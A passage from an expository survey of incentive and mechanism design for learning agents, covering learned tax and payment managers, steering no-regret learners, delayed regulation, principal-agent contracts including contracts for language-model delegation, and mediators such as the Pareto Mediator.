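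In the prisoner's dilemma, payments fell toward zero even while the manager was on. By the time it switched from rewards to fines, as described earlier, the agents rarely defected. The low payments therefore depend on a continuing threat of fines, which lowers the agents' guaranteed payoff.

This manager also needs access to the agents' policy parameters, which it uses to calculate exactly how they will learn. When it instead estimated the gradients from observed play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average amount it handed out or collected per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have reasons to hide their inner workings. They suggest inferring the agents' policies from their actions, but leave that to future work.

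A manager that could only move money from one agent to the other still achieved 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma. In Stag Hunt it averaged 69.2%, with large differences between runs. Baumann and colleagues suspect this is because mutual defection has to become less attractive in Stag Hunt, and redistribution cannot make it less attractive for both agents at once.

### Measuring what the agents have learned

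Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to games with many steps. Their method, MetaGrad, repeats a cycle:

1. The agents play under the current payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy from that experience.
3. The updated agents play again.
4. The manager measures welfare in the new play, traces it back through the agents' updates to the payments, and adjusts the payments.

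In the next cycle, the agents learn from their play in step 3. Step 4 again multiplies the effect of the payments on learning by the effect of learning on welfare. But Baumann and colleagues evaluated welfare at the agents' old policies, while MetaGrad uses the agents' behavior after they have learned.

In Escape Room, one of the test games, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door. The door opens only if a certain number of other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. When two of five agents must pull the lever, the best possible total is about 26, which is 30 for three exits minus 2 for pulling the lever and slightly more than 2 in payments. MetaGrad reached this optimum and the one of about 40 for ten agents and five lever-pullers. The method of Baumann and colleagues became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues extended it to this game.

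A manager trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the manager's settings. Payments below 1 have no effect in this game, and the benefit of a larger payment appears only in later episodes, after the agents have learned from it. The manager could therefore link a payment to its benefit only by luck.

The optimal outcome is very unequal. A lever-puller gets barely more than 0, because the payment just covers its cost, while an agent that leaves gets 10. A manager that maximizes the sum of payoffs minus its own spending gains nothing from a more even split.

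MetaGrad also worked in Cleanup, a game of picking apples and cleaning like the one described earlier, where it paid one of two agents to clean while the other collected apples. Under the ordinary manager, both agents mostly competed for apples. In Gather-Trade-Build, the economy of the AI Economist, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than both US tax rates and an ordinary learned manager without a curriculum, although Yang and colleagues ran each method only four times. Equality was lower than under the US rates, but even low-skilled agents had higher incomes because they sold more materials. Ordinary reinforcement learning had less trouble here than in the other games because agents earn some income at any tax rate, so the manager always has something to learn from.

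One run in this economy shows the danger of setting taxes only for their immediate effect. Early in training, the manager learned to raise welfare immediately by taxing skilled agents heavily, which made incomes almost equal. The agents then learned that earning more was not worthwhile, and productivity fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900. Productivity recovered after the manager changed its rates.

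### Agents that have already learned to respond

A Stackelberg leader avoids this mistake by judging each policy by what the agents do once they have fully adapted. Retraining the agents after every policy change is slow, so Gerstgrasser and Parkes do most of the training in advance. The agents first train against a different random leader in each episode, with a description of its policy added to their usual observations. They learn to best-respond to any leader from its description alone, so the real leader can then train against them without retraining them after each change.

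The description consists of the leader's answers to a fixed set of questions. For a repeated prisoner's dilemma, three are enough: what does the leader do in the first round, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects? The leader answers them at the start of every training episode, and its answers count as actions, so it can learn from their consequences.

This removes the cause of the failure described earlier, in which a manager cannot learn against agents that best-respond instantly. An agent may cooperate only because the leader would retaliate if it defected. But if the agent always cooperates, the leader never retaliates, and so gains no experience of why its threat matters. The questions make the leader declare its threat in every episode.

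Across 12 repeated two-player games, this leader came close to the best possible score in about 50,000 steps. An earlier method by Balaguer and colleagues reached similar scores after 1.28 billion steps, but they published only final results, so their leader may have finished learning much sooner. A third method retrained the agents with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and needed at least 500,000 steps. This leader's approach suits games in which a few answers fully describe the leader's policy.

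Gerstgrasser and Parkes also tested it on a modified version of the video game *Space Invaders*, in which one player receives bullets and can sell them to the other. The seller earns 0.1 for each alien it shoots and the buyer earns 1, so both gain from trading a bullet at any price between about 0.1 and just under 1. When the seller led, it learned to charge the highest price the buyer would accept, and when the buyer led, it learned to accept only the lowest price the seller would take. In both cases the leader took most of the gains, even though the follower could refuse to trade. A good method for training leaders therefore doesn't protect the agents they lead unless the leader's objective includes those agents' welfare.

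### Steering agents by their regret

MetaGrad and the method of Baumann and colleagues use the agents' internal parameters, and Gerstgrasser and Parkes train the agents. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less. Its manager knows the game and observes how the agents play, but all it knows about how they learn is that their regret grows slowly.

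Regret measures how much better an agent could have done with hindsight. If xᵢᵗ is agent i's strategy in round t, and vᵢᵗ(x) is what strategy x would have earned it in that round, including payments, its regret after T rounds is:

max over x of Σₜ vᵢᵗ(x) − Σₜ vᵢᵗ(xᵢᵗ)

An agent's regret is the income it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round, minus its actual income. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round approaches zero. Many standard algorithms keep regret to roughly √T.

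The manager wants to move no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium using only payments, with no fines. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is always enough. Suppose the agents start in a bad equilibrium. They can stay there as long as the manager's offers leave it an equilibrium. If the offers break it, the agents can play in a way that costs the manager more than half a unit, where payoffs range from 0 to 1. With a total budget of B, this can happen fewer than 2B times. Once the budget is spent, the agents can remain in the bad equilibrium forever. Their few mistakes before then add no more regret than a no-regret learner is allowed.

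The average payment per round can nevertheless shrink to zero. In a game where all agents move once and at the same time, the manager makes this offer to each agent:

- α, a small bonus, if the agent plays its part in the target equilibrium and so does everyone else
- 1 + α if the agent plays its part and somebody else does not
- nothing if the agent does not play its part

If the others play their parts, the agent cannot gain by deviating, because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus breaks any tie. If another agent deviates, the payment of 1 covers the most that the agent could gain by deviating too. Playing its part is therefore always better by at least α. Each round in which the agent does something else adds at least α to its regret, so a limit on regret also limits the number of such rounds.

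A smaller α reduces the bonus but lets the agents take longer to learn, and the manager must pay the larger compensation until they do. For n agents whose regret is at most R(T), Zhang and colleagues set α to √(4nR(T)/T), which keeps the average payment to each agent below 2α. With two agents and regret of √T, this limit is about 0.057 after 100 million rounds and 0.0057 after a trillion. The limit on the total paid to each agent rises from about 5.7 million to 5.7 billion over the same period, because the number of rounds grows faster than the limit on the average payment falls.

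The offer extends the promises of Monderer and Tennenholtz and, like them, cannot secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for almost no payment. Baumann and colleagues' manager could do so only by threatening fines.

Agents are harder to steer in games with several moves in sequence if the manager sees only the moves they make, not what they would have done in other situations. The manager may then have to tie its payment to a situation that rarely occurs, so the payment must be large. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on the payment per round works for all such games. If the limit can grow over time, average payments still fall toward zero, but more slowly.

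### Private costs and voluntary participation

A manager often does not know what its agents want. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of countries that share polluted waters. An international planner taxes or subsidizes each country according to its cleanup effort and the pollution level, without knowing how much the country minds pollution or what cleanup costs it. If the planner knew both, it could calculate taxes and subsidies that add up to zero and make the best collective plan the countries' only equilibrium.

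Instead, it estimates the costs from how the countries respond each season, and sets payments as if its estimates were correct. It also adds small random changes, called probes, to the payments, because it can learn little from responses to nearly constant payments. It shrinks the probes over time because each one moves the countries slightly away from the best plan. Zhang and colleagues prove that both the average loss in welfare and the average surplus or deficit go to zero. With two bodies of water and the best choice of probes, halving the guaranteed limit on the average loss takes roughly 32 times as many seasons.

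In a simulation with three countries, the probing planner's estimates kept improving, while those of a planner that did not probe stalled at a much larger error. However, the proof assumes that the countries play the exact equilibrium of each season's game. A country that knew the planner was studying it might clean up less than it would like, so that its costs appear high and it receives larger subsidies later.

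The method also does not ensure individual rationality. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) requires it. In this paper, a regulator moves money among agents that keep adjusting their actions toward higher payoffs. The payments must always sum to zero, and each agent must end up with at least what it earned in a baseline equilibrium, such as the one without a regulator. Within these limits, the regulator steers the agents to the outcome with the highest social welfare.

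Yan and colleagues found that giving priority to one agent can make it impossible for anyone to benefit, because the budget must balance. Suppose three firms earn 10 in total without regulation and could earn 12. A regulator that weights them equally chooses the outcome worth 12 and has 2 to share. A regulator that cares mainly about the first firm may prefer an outcome in which that firm earns more before transfers and the others earn much less. If the total falls to 10, the lowest level at which nobody loses, every firm, including the favored one, ends up with what it earned without regulation.

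The regulator in this framework knows the payoffs, so it does not solve the planner's problem of private costs. Yan and colleagues note that earlier theorems rule out achieving efficiency, individual rationality and a balanced budget together in some games where agents have private information.

### Steering without payments

A manager that takes part in the game can also influence agents by how it plays. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) studies learners that keep a running total of what each action would have earned and shift toward actions with higher totals, as many no-regret algorithms do. The manager's own actions determine those earnings, so it can change the totals without paying anyone.

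Zhang and colleagues prove that a controller can steer a single learner to any mix of all the learner's actions if and only if two conditions hold. First, the controller has a mixed strategy that uses all of its own actions and leaves the learner indifferent among the learner's actions. Second, the controller can shift the learner's relative payoffs in every direction by varying that strategy. For several learners at once, they give only sufficient conditions.

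Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions. If the controller plays each action a third of the time, the learner is indifferent, and if the controller then plays rock more often, the learner drifts toward paper. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition because defecting is dominant. A controller therefore can't steer the learner through its play alone in this kind of game, which is where a manager most needs to change the payoffs.

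This kind of control is hard to detect with the four tests of autonomy. The learner keeps its goals and its actions, nobody imposes a payment on it, and everything it observes is true. Yet the controller can steer it toward almost any behavior, and may have bad intentions. Zhang and colleagues mention a trader who manipulates competitors' pricing algorithms to profit more from a market.

### A regulator that reacts too late

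All these managers act on recent information. Real regulators must collect reports and deliberate, and by the time they act, the agents may have changed their behavior. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how such a delay affects a population in which agents benefit from breaking the rules unless the regulator punishes them.

Let x be the share of rule-breakers, a the advantage of breaking the rules, C the cost of punishment and p the probability of punishment, which rises with the share of rule-breakers that the regulator sees. With a delay of Δ, the share changes at the rate:

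dx/dt = x(1 − x) [a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

Without a delay, the share settles at the level x\* where the expected punishment equals the advantage. With a delay, the regulator is still lenient when rule-breaking starts to spread, because it sees the earlier, lower level. Once it sees the rise it cracks down, and it keeps punishing after the agents have retreated. Rule-breaking then falls too far, the regulator eventually relaxes, and the cycle starts again. The swings persist if the delay exceeds:

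Δ_c = π / (2 C x\*(1 − x\*) p′(x\*))

At this point, the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. It is strongest as the population passes through x\*, so it pushes the population past it. p′(x\*) measures how sharply punishment increases around x\*, so a regulator that reacts more sharply can tolerate less delay. In Itkin's numerical example, the critical delay is about 0.47 units of time, and doubling the sharpness of the response cuts it to about 0.25.

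Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network, each of which could be loyal, moderate or radical. A run counted as a runaway if the share of radicals rose above 40% at any time in its second half. The average share over that half never exceeded 30%. Agents that ignored the regulator never produced a runaway. Agents that reacted immediately to its latest signal were completely stable without a delay, but produced runaways in 96% of runs with a delay of 8 steps. Agents that used Q-learning produced runaways in 32% of runs with a delay of 8 steps and 66% with a delay of 20. Their memory of past punishments made them slower to exploit each lenient period.

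In a last experiment, with a delay of 6 steps, Itkin replaced the fixed regulator with one that learned how strongly to enforce the rules. It aimed to reduce both the share of radicals and the use of force. The agents were Q-learners in both conditions:

| Regulator | Stable | Oscillating | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Learned | 40% | 40% | 20% |

With 50 runs per condition, runaways fell from 16 to 10, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. If the improvement is real, most of it came from runaways becoming smaller oscillations, since only two more runs were stable. The learned regulator received the same outdated signal as the fixed one, so it could change the strength of its interventions but not their delay.

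Time-scale separation does not remove this problem by itself. A manager that waits for the agents to settle and measures their behavior before changing its policy responds slowly but has good information. Itkin's regulator, by contrast, adjusted punishment at every step using outdated information.

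## Contracts: paying self-interested workers for results

Most of the managers described so far can see what the agents do, but many employers see only the results. They can't be sure whether a salesperson won or lost a deal because of effort or luck. Economists call this problem hidden action, and their usual remedy is a contract that ties payment to the outcome. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a manager to write such contracts. Their contracts respect limited liability, which means that payments can never be negative, so a worker who fails gets nothing but doesn't owe the manager anything.

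### The price of hidden effort

In their running example, an agent can work or idle. Work costs it 0.8 and leads to a good outcome 90% of the time. Idling costs nothing and leads to a good outcome 10% of the time. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the manager, and a bad one is worth nothing. If the manager pays b for a good outcome, the agent expects:

working: 0.9b − 0.8

idling: 0.1b

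The agent does at least as well by working as by idling once b reaches 1. Ivanov and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does what the manager prefers, so a payment of 1 is enough to get it to work. The manager then nets 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5, compared with 0.1 × 14/9 ≈ 0.16 if it pays nothing. The agent nets 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

This 0.1 is what the agent would earn by idling under the same contract and hoping for luck. The manager has to match it because it can neither see effort nor punish failure. If it could do either, it could keep the 0.1 for itself:

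| Situation | Cheapest contract that gets the agent to work | Manager nets | Agent nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | none, so the agent idles | 0.16 | 0 |
| Manager sees effort | 0.8 for working | 0.6 | 0 |
| Effort hidden, fines allowed | 0.9 for a good outcome, a fine of 0.1 for a bad one | 0.6 | 0 |
| Effort hidden, limited liability | 1 for a good outcome | 0.5 | 0.1 |

### Promises and threats over several steps

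Ivanov and colleagues then let the agent face the same choice twice. If the manager offers to pay 1 for a good outcome each time, it nets 1 in total and the agent nets 0.2.

The manager can do better with a threat. Suppose it announces that it will offer a second contract only if the first outcome is good. The agent now risks losing the 0.1 it expects from the second contract, so a payment of 0.9 is enough to make it work at the first step. The agent's total falls to 0.1, while the manager's rises to about 1.06. (Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04, because they count a second step without a contract as worthless to the manager, although an idle agent still succeeds one time in ten.)

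But even an agent that works gets a bad outcome 10% of the time. The manager would then prefer to abandon its threat to withhold a second contract, since offering one is worth 0.5 to it and withholding one is worth only 0.16. A Stackelberg equilibrium allows such threats because the leader commits in advance. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules them out because each side's plan must remain its best choice from every situation onward, including those neither side expected to reach. Ivanov and colleagues chose the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which can slightly lower the manager's payoff but avoids cutting off an agent that was unlucky or still learning.

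The algorithm finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium by alternating between the manager and the agent. The manager starts with any policy, such as paying nothing. The agent works out its best response to every contract the manager might offer now, assuming the manager will follow its current policy afterwards. The manager then works out its best policy against that agent, and the cycle repeats. If the interaction lasts T steps, the algorithm reaches the equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. Nothing follows the last step, so the first round settles it, the next settles the step before, and so on back to the start.

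Gerstgrasser and Parkes showed that the same procedure can miss the Stackelberg equilibrium. If the manager can see the agent's actions and starts by paying nothing, one round is enough, and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. But the rounds may never settle if the actions are hidden and there is no fixed end.

The proof assumes that both sides solve their problems exactly. In larger problems, both learn approximate solutions, and small errors can sharply reduce the manager's payoff. If the manager in the example pays 0.99 instead of 1, the agent idles and the manager's payoff drops from 0.5 to about 0.06. If the manager pays 1.05, its payoff is still 0.455. Ivanov and colleagues therefore propose "nudging", paying slightly more than the calculated minimum. They prove that a margin of twice the error in the manager's estimate of the agent's values is enough to keep the agent choosing the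 action the manager intends. The margin costs more when work and idling lead to similar outcomes, because a bonus for success then also rewards idling.

In tests on randomly generated projects with 1,023 possible situations, against an agent that responded perfectly, the learned contracts brought the manager's payoff within about 2% of the optimum without any nudging. The manager aimed for the right action in only about 90% of situations, so most of its mistakes were probably in situations that rarely arose or mattered little.

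### The Coin Game

Ivanov and colleagues tested contracts with more than one agent in the Coin Game, a standard social dilemma. A red agent and a blue agent move around a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps, picking up red and blue coins. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each coin of its own color and 0.2 for each coin of the other color. Their total reward is highest if they leave each other's coins alone, but selfish agents take both kinds.

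The manager recommends an action to each agent at every step and pays those that follow it. It sees every action, so effort is no longer hidden. It aims mainly to maximize the agents' total reward from coins, and secondarily to pay as little as possible. Like the outside party of Monderer and Tennenholtz, it tries to make following the recommendation each agent's best choice whatever the other does.

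After training the manager, Ivanov and colleagues fixed its policy and trained new agents from scratch under it. The manager had no access to these agents' internal values. The new agents collected close to the maximum total and followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of situations. The manager paid them a little over 30% of what they earned from coins. Agents occasionally found a slightly more profitable policy by departing from the recommendations, but on average they gained almost nothing by doing so.

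The researchers compared this with a hand-coded rule, adapted from work by Christoffersen and colleagues, that pays each agent a fixed fraction of the other's reward. They set the fraction so both schemes paid out the same share of the total. The hand-coded rule did much worse because it paid too much in some situations and too little in others, where agents went back to taking each other's coins.

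A smaller version of the game, on a grid of 3 by 3 squares, was harder for the manager. Payments of about 30% again seemed sufficient in training, but new agents fell short of the best total and did no better than under the hand-coded rule. These agents had found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than following the recommendations. Ivanov and colleagues suspect the cause was a shortcut in training, which had each agent either follow every recommendation in an episode or ignore them all, although real agents can follow some and ignore others.

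Nudging fixed this failure. When the manager paid an extra 10% of the total reward, the new agents reached the best total, while the hand-coded rule still fell short with the same extra money. The researchers found the failure only because they tested the contracts on agents that had not trained with the manager. For several of the systems described earlier, including the AI Economist's simulations, the reported results come mainly from agents that trained alongside the manager.

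### Finding the smallest payment that works

In Ivanov and colleagues' work, the manager reads the agents' values directly during training. A manager that hires agents from other owners would have to infer what they will accept. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes inferring this by trial and error when the manager sees an agent's actions but doesn't know what they cost the agent.

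The manager first searches for the smallest payment that gets the agent to take each action in each situation. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.8. The manager offers 1 for a batch of episodes, and the agent usually takes the action. The manager then offers 0.5 and later 0.75, which the agent usually turns down, then 0.875, and so closes in on 0.8. In the second phase, the manager treats these payments as known prices and learns which actions to buy. Helou proves that the average welfare loss per episode shrinks toward zero if the agent's regret grows slowly enough and every situation comes up often enough during the search.

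The condition on regret excludes agents that might exaggerate their costs to be paid more later, as the countries sharing polluted waters might. Exaggerating this way means turning down fair offers and losing income in the short run. A patient agent might accept that loss, but a learner with low regret would not keep doing so.

Helou's simulation illustrates only the general idea. The agent's aim was to reach a goal quickly, and it learned to take a fast, polluting route. With a fixed subsidy for a cleaner detour, it took the detour more often, welfare rose and pollution fell. Helou set the subsidy to offset the agent's cost, so the simulation did not test the two-phase search.

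### Workers with hidden skills and preferences

A manager needs to know what a worker can do as well as what bonus it will accept. In *M3RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) built a manager for teams whose workers differ in their preferences and skills, and may like tasks they are bad at. The manager doesn't know these preferences or skills in advance. It offers each worker a contract consisting of a goal and a bonus for reaching it. The worker signs only if its liking for that goal plus the bonus exceeds its liking for every other goal.

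The manager pays only for success, but a failed contract still wastes time. Workers don't consider their own skills when deciding whether to sign, so they may accept tasks they can't do. The manager can therefore treat a refusal as a sign that the bonus was too low, and a signed contract without a result as a sign that the worker lacks the skill.

The system has three parts:

- A performance history for each worker, which estimates how likely the worker is to reach each goal within a given time for each bonus. It carries over from one episode to the next.
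- A "mind tracker", a neural network that follows what the worker has done in the current episode. It learns partly by predicting the worker's next action.
- A manager module, which combines this information about the whole team and chooses a goal and a bonus for each worker.

The manager also has to explore, because it can learn whether a worker is able to do something only by letting it try. Standard exploration would sometimes replace a goal at random before the worker could finish it. Shu and Tian instead give a worker a random goal at the start of some episodes and keep it for the whole episode.

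The experiments used two simulated environments. In Resource Collection, four workers gather four types of resources. The manager earns 3 for each item that a worker collects under a contract and pays a bonus of 1 or 2. Each worker values its favorite resource at 1 and the others at 0. In the hardest version, each worker can collect only one type, and its favorite changes randomly every episode, so the manager can't infer it from the worker's performance history. In Crafting, eight workers gather materials and make items from them. The manager earns 10 for each top-level item and nothing for the intermediate steps, which it must pay for first.

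For each training episode, Shu and Tian drew a team from a population of 40 workers. Their manager outperformed the alternatives in every setting and came close to a manager that was given every worker's true skills and preferences. The alternatives included a manager that treated each worker as a separate trial-and-error problem and one that identified workers by their behavior in the last 20 episodes. The one that used recent behavior learned extremely slowly in Resource Collection and learned nothing in Crafting. Performance in Crafting also depended heavily on predicting the workers' actions and on forecasting completed goals and bonuses separately instead of as a single profit figure.

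The manager also adapted quickly to staff turnover. One test replaced 75% of the team every 2,000 episodes, mostly with workers the manager had never encountered, and its performance stayed close to that of the fully informed manager. A manager with standard exploration had performed about as well during training but never caught up in this test.

The right contract length depended on the task. In Resource Collection, the manager did best when it could revise its offers at every step. In Crafting, it needed longer contracts, because a worker may have to wait for others to finish their part before it can show what it can do.

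Most of these workers followed fixed rules. Shu and Tian also tested the manager with 40 workers trained by reinforcement learning, and it learned more slowly but eventually did about as well. Those workers had finished training before they worked with the manager, so none could learn to hold out for a higher bonus. The experiments show that a manager can learn about workers who act on their preferences, but leave open whether it can do so when workers try to hide them.

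### Contracts for language models

Hidden action is a practical problem for companies that sell the services of AI agents. A customer sees the answer but not which model produced it or how much computation went into it. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), Sreenivas and Larson study a contract that gives the agent a share α of the value of its work. The agent pays for each token, the unit of text that a language model processes. If it spends x tokens at a cost of c each, its answers have quality:

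q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest quality the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. The agent spends nothing unless its share, α, exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above τ, it chooses a quality of M(1 − τ/α), and the customer's best offer is a share of √τ. For example, if τ is 0.04 and M is 90% accuracy, the customer's best offer is 20%, and the agent will reach 72% accuracy. The agent would reach 86.4% if it received the full value of its work, but the customer would have nothing left.

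If the agent can also choose between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, it may switch to the better model only when its share reaches a threshold. Near that threshold, a slightly larger share can suddenly improve quality. Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge tests. When both sides learned by simple trial-and-error algorithms, they ended up close to the predicted contract and response.

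Whoever pays for the tokens is the party with something to gain here. It is less clear that a language model itself responds to pay. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both employer and worker in a game with costly effort. As employers, the models preferred enforceable contracts to trust-based ones, and their behavior moved closer to the game's equilibrium when they deliberated more.

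Reasoning well about payoffs in a game is different from working harder for a reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested two language models on 60 everyday assistant tasks with checkable results, in 240 runs overall. Wording the prompt in terms of incentives had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources the agents actually received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su calculates that this spending pays for itself only where agents would otherwise succeed less than about 21% of the time.

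Su calls such resources an incentive if they depend on the agent's past results. But a larger budget can improve results just by letting the agent do more, so this experiment doesn't show that the models acted to get more resources. A manager that relies on promised bonuses should first check that its agents respond to them.

### Managers for mixed teams

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, propose the "Manager Agent" as a shared challenge for researchers. This manager would break a project into tasks, assign them to people and AI agents, and adjust the plan as work proceeds. Like the manager in M3RL, it would have to infer the abilities, reliability and intentions of new teammates from little experience. In the paper's mathematical model, each worker can have its own reward and may put its own tasks ahead of the project.

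They also released a simulator, MA-Gym, and tried three managers built on GPT-5 on 20 projects, such as a marketing campaign and a university accreditation, with five runs of each:

| Manager | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a random type of action each time | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasons step by step before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns all tasks at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

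The manager that assigned everything at the start and then left the workers alone achieved the most goals. Continued management helped with rules and paperwork but slowed projects down, often because tasks had to wait for people. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

The manager in Masters and colleagues' challenge can inspect work, rearrange and assign tasks, and send messages, but it cannot offer workers bonuses. If a worker's interests differ from the project's, the manager has to rely on assignment and persuasion.

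*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) does use an incentive. A leader sets a quality target and a subsidy for a language-model agent. The agent's follower component then chooses how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed to make the prompt and how much to use tools. With a subsidy of 0.4, the follower counts only 60% of its token cost, so it should be willing to use more tokens to improve quality. It also loses utility if it misses the target.

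Wang compared five strategies across 300 turns of conversation in total. The selected controller used 581 tokens per turn, 17.4% fewer than a cautious fixed policy. Its quality was 0.894, compared with 0.899 for the fixed policy. The sample was too small to detect a difference of this size, so the result does not prove that quality was equal.

The experiment is weak evidence that the subsidy works. The follower is a model trained to imitate example choices that Wang labeled by rules of thumb, so the experiment did not show it acting in its own interest. Before correction, 79.7% of its choices crossed at least one safe limit, so Wang added a final step that forces them into a fixed range. The savings may come from this step as much as from the leader's incentives. Wang does not claim to have found an equilibrium.

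### What a manager gains by knowing its workers

The contracts of Ivanov and colleagues and of Shu and Tian pass all four autonomy tests. Limited liability rules out fines, so these contracts, like the subsidy in the prisoner's dilemma, can't lower an agent's guaranteed payoff. They can still leave an agent worse off, as the offer to the two hunters did.

Wang's system does worse on the tests. The final correction overrides the follower's choices, so the follower doesn't keep all its actions. The subsidy changes how heavily the follower weighs the cost of tokens, but the tokens cost just as much as before, so it is closer to rewriting the follower's goal than to an ordinary payment.

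None of the tests measures how much the manager knows about an agent, although this largely determines how the two divide the gains. In the example with hidden effort, the agent gains 0.1 only because the manager can't see whether it worked. A manager that could see the agent's effort would pay 0.8, which would leave the agent with no gain, and the agent would still pass every test.

Inferring preferences has the same effect in M3RL. A bonus of 2 is enough to persuade any worker to collect any resource it can, while a bonus of 1 is enough if the resource is the worker's favorite. A manager that doesn't know the worker's favorite may have to offer 2 to be sure the worker accepts. Once it knows, it can pay 1 for that resource and keep 2 of the 3 that the item is worth. The worker then earns less for collecting the resource it prefers. Shu and Tian reward their manager for this, since its objective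 is the value of completed goals minus the bonuses it pays.

The same records affect which workers get hired. In Crafting, a bonus of 0 means the manager doesn't hire the worker, so a worker with a poor record can lose the chance to improve it. Masters and colleagues warn that a manager could learn to give one group of workers the desirable tasks and another the tedious ones, and they propose making fairness part of its objective. They also point out that monitoring exposes workers' private messages, and suggest techniques that reveal a team's overall performance but not each member's contribution. Such techniques would make it harder for the manager to find the lowest bonus each worker will accept.

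## Mediators that agents are free to decline

A mediator offers to make agents' moves for them. It doesn't change their payoffs, so unlike a manager that writes contracts, it needs no money to pay for results. Each agent chooses whether to delegate its move or act for itself. The mediator then plays for everyone who delegated, and its moves can depend on which agents did. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), separately from their work on promised payments.

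### Delegating in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a mediator joins the earlier prisoner's dilemma and announces a plan. If both agents delegate, it will cooperate for both. If only one delegates, it will defect for that one. An agent's payoffs are then:

| The agent | Other cooperates on its own | Other defects on its own | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates on its own | 3 | 0 | 0 |
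| defects on its own | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| delegates | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating gives an agent the same payoff as defecting if the other agent acts for itself, and 2 more if the other agent also delegates. It always gives a higher payoff than cooperating without the mediator. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating, and if both delegate, each gets 3. Delegating still guarantees a payoff of at least 1, because the mediator never cooperates on behalf of an agent whose partner might defect.

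The plan makes each agent's cooperation conditional on the other's. The agents can't arrange this themselves, because they move at the same time and either could break a promise. The plan also costs nothing, whereas the cheapest scheme of promised payments cost 2. But it works only if the agents trust the mediator to follow it, and if an agent that delegates can't then defect.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. An agent whose partner always defects gets 1 whether it delegates or not, so it has no reason to switch to delegating. If there is any chance that the partner will delegate, however, delegating is the better choice.

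Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, where all agents are in the same position, some mediator can reach the highest possible total welfare with everyone willing to delegate. They were mainly interested in plans that remain stable even when agents can leave as a group. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found fair and efficient plans of this kind for routing. Peleg and Procaccia worked out exactly which social goals a mediator can achieve under this stricter condition. These results concern fixed plans, so they don't show how a mediator could find a good plan in a game too complicated to analyze by hand.

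### The Pareto Mediator

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, proposed a mediator that computes its moves from the agents' payoffs. Each agent submits a move and states whether it delegates. Let s be the submitted moves, D the set of agents that delegate, and uᵢ(s) agent i's payoff if everyone plays as submitted. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator looks for new moves s′ that:

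maximize the sum of uᵢ(s′) over all agents i in D

subject to: uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every agent i in D, and s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every agent j outside D

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does best to delegate and submit "defect". If both agents do so, the mediator replaces the submitted moves, which would give them 1 each, with mutual cooperation. An agent that submits "cooperate" against "defect" gets 0, because every other outcome would give its partner less than 4. The submitted move thus serves as a bargaining position, and the agents cooperate only after both have submitted "defect".

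The mediator guarantees that no delegating agent gets less than it would have if everyone had played as submitted. With two agents, this means that delegating a move is never worse than playing it oneself. McAleer and colleagues note that delegating can be worse with three or more agents, as in the following public goods game. Each of three agents can put 1 unit into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all three. A contributor gets back only 2/3 of its own unit, so nobody contributes and everyone nets 0. If all three delegate, the mediator contributes for all of them and each nets 1. If only two delegate, contributing for both still nets each of them 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, so the mediator does it. The third agent then nets 4/3 without contributing, more than the 1 it would net by delegating.

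McAleer and colleagues compared their mediator with a "Punishing Mediator" based on earlier theory. The Punishing Mediator maximizes total welfare if every agent delegates. Otherwise, it uses the agents that delegate to punish those that don't. This gives agents a strong reason to delegate together, but agents that are still learning rarely all delegate at once, and until they do, the punishments also hurt the delegating agents.

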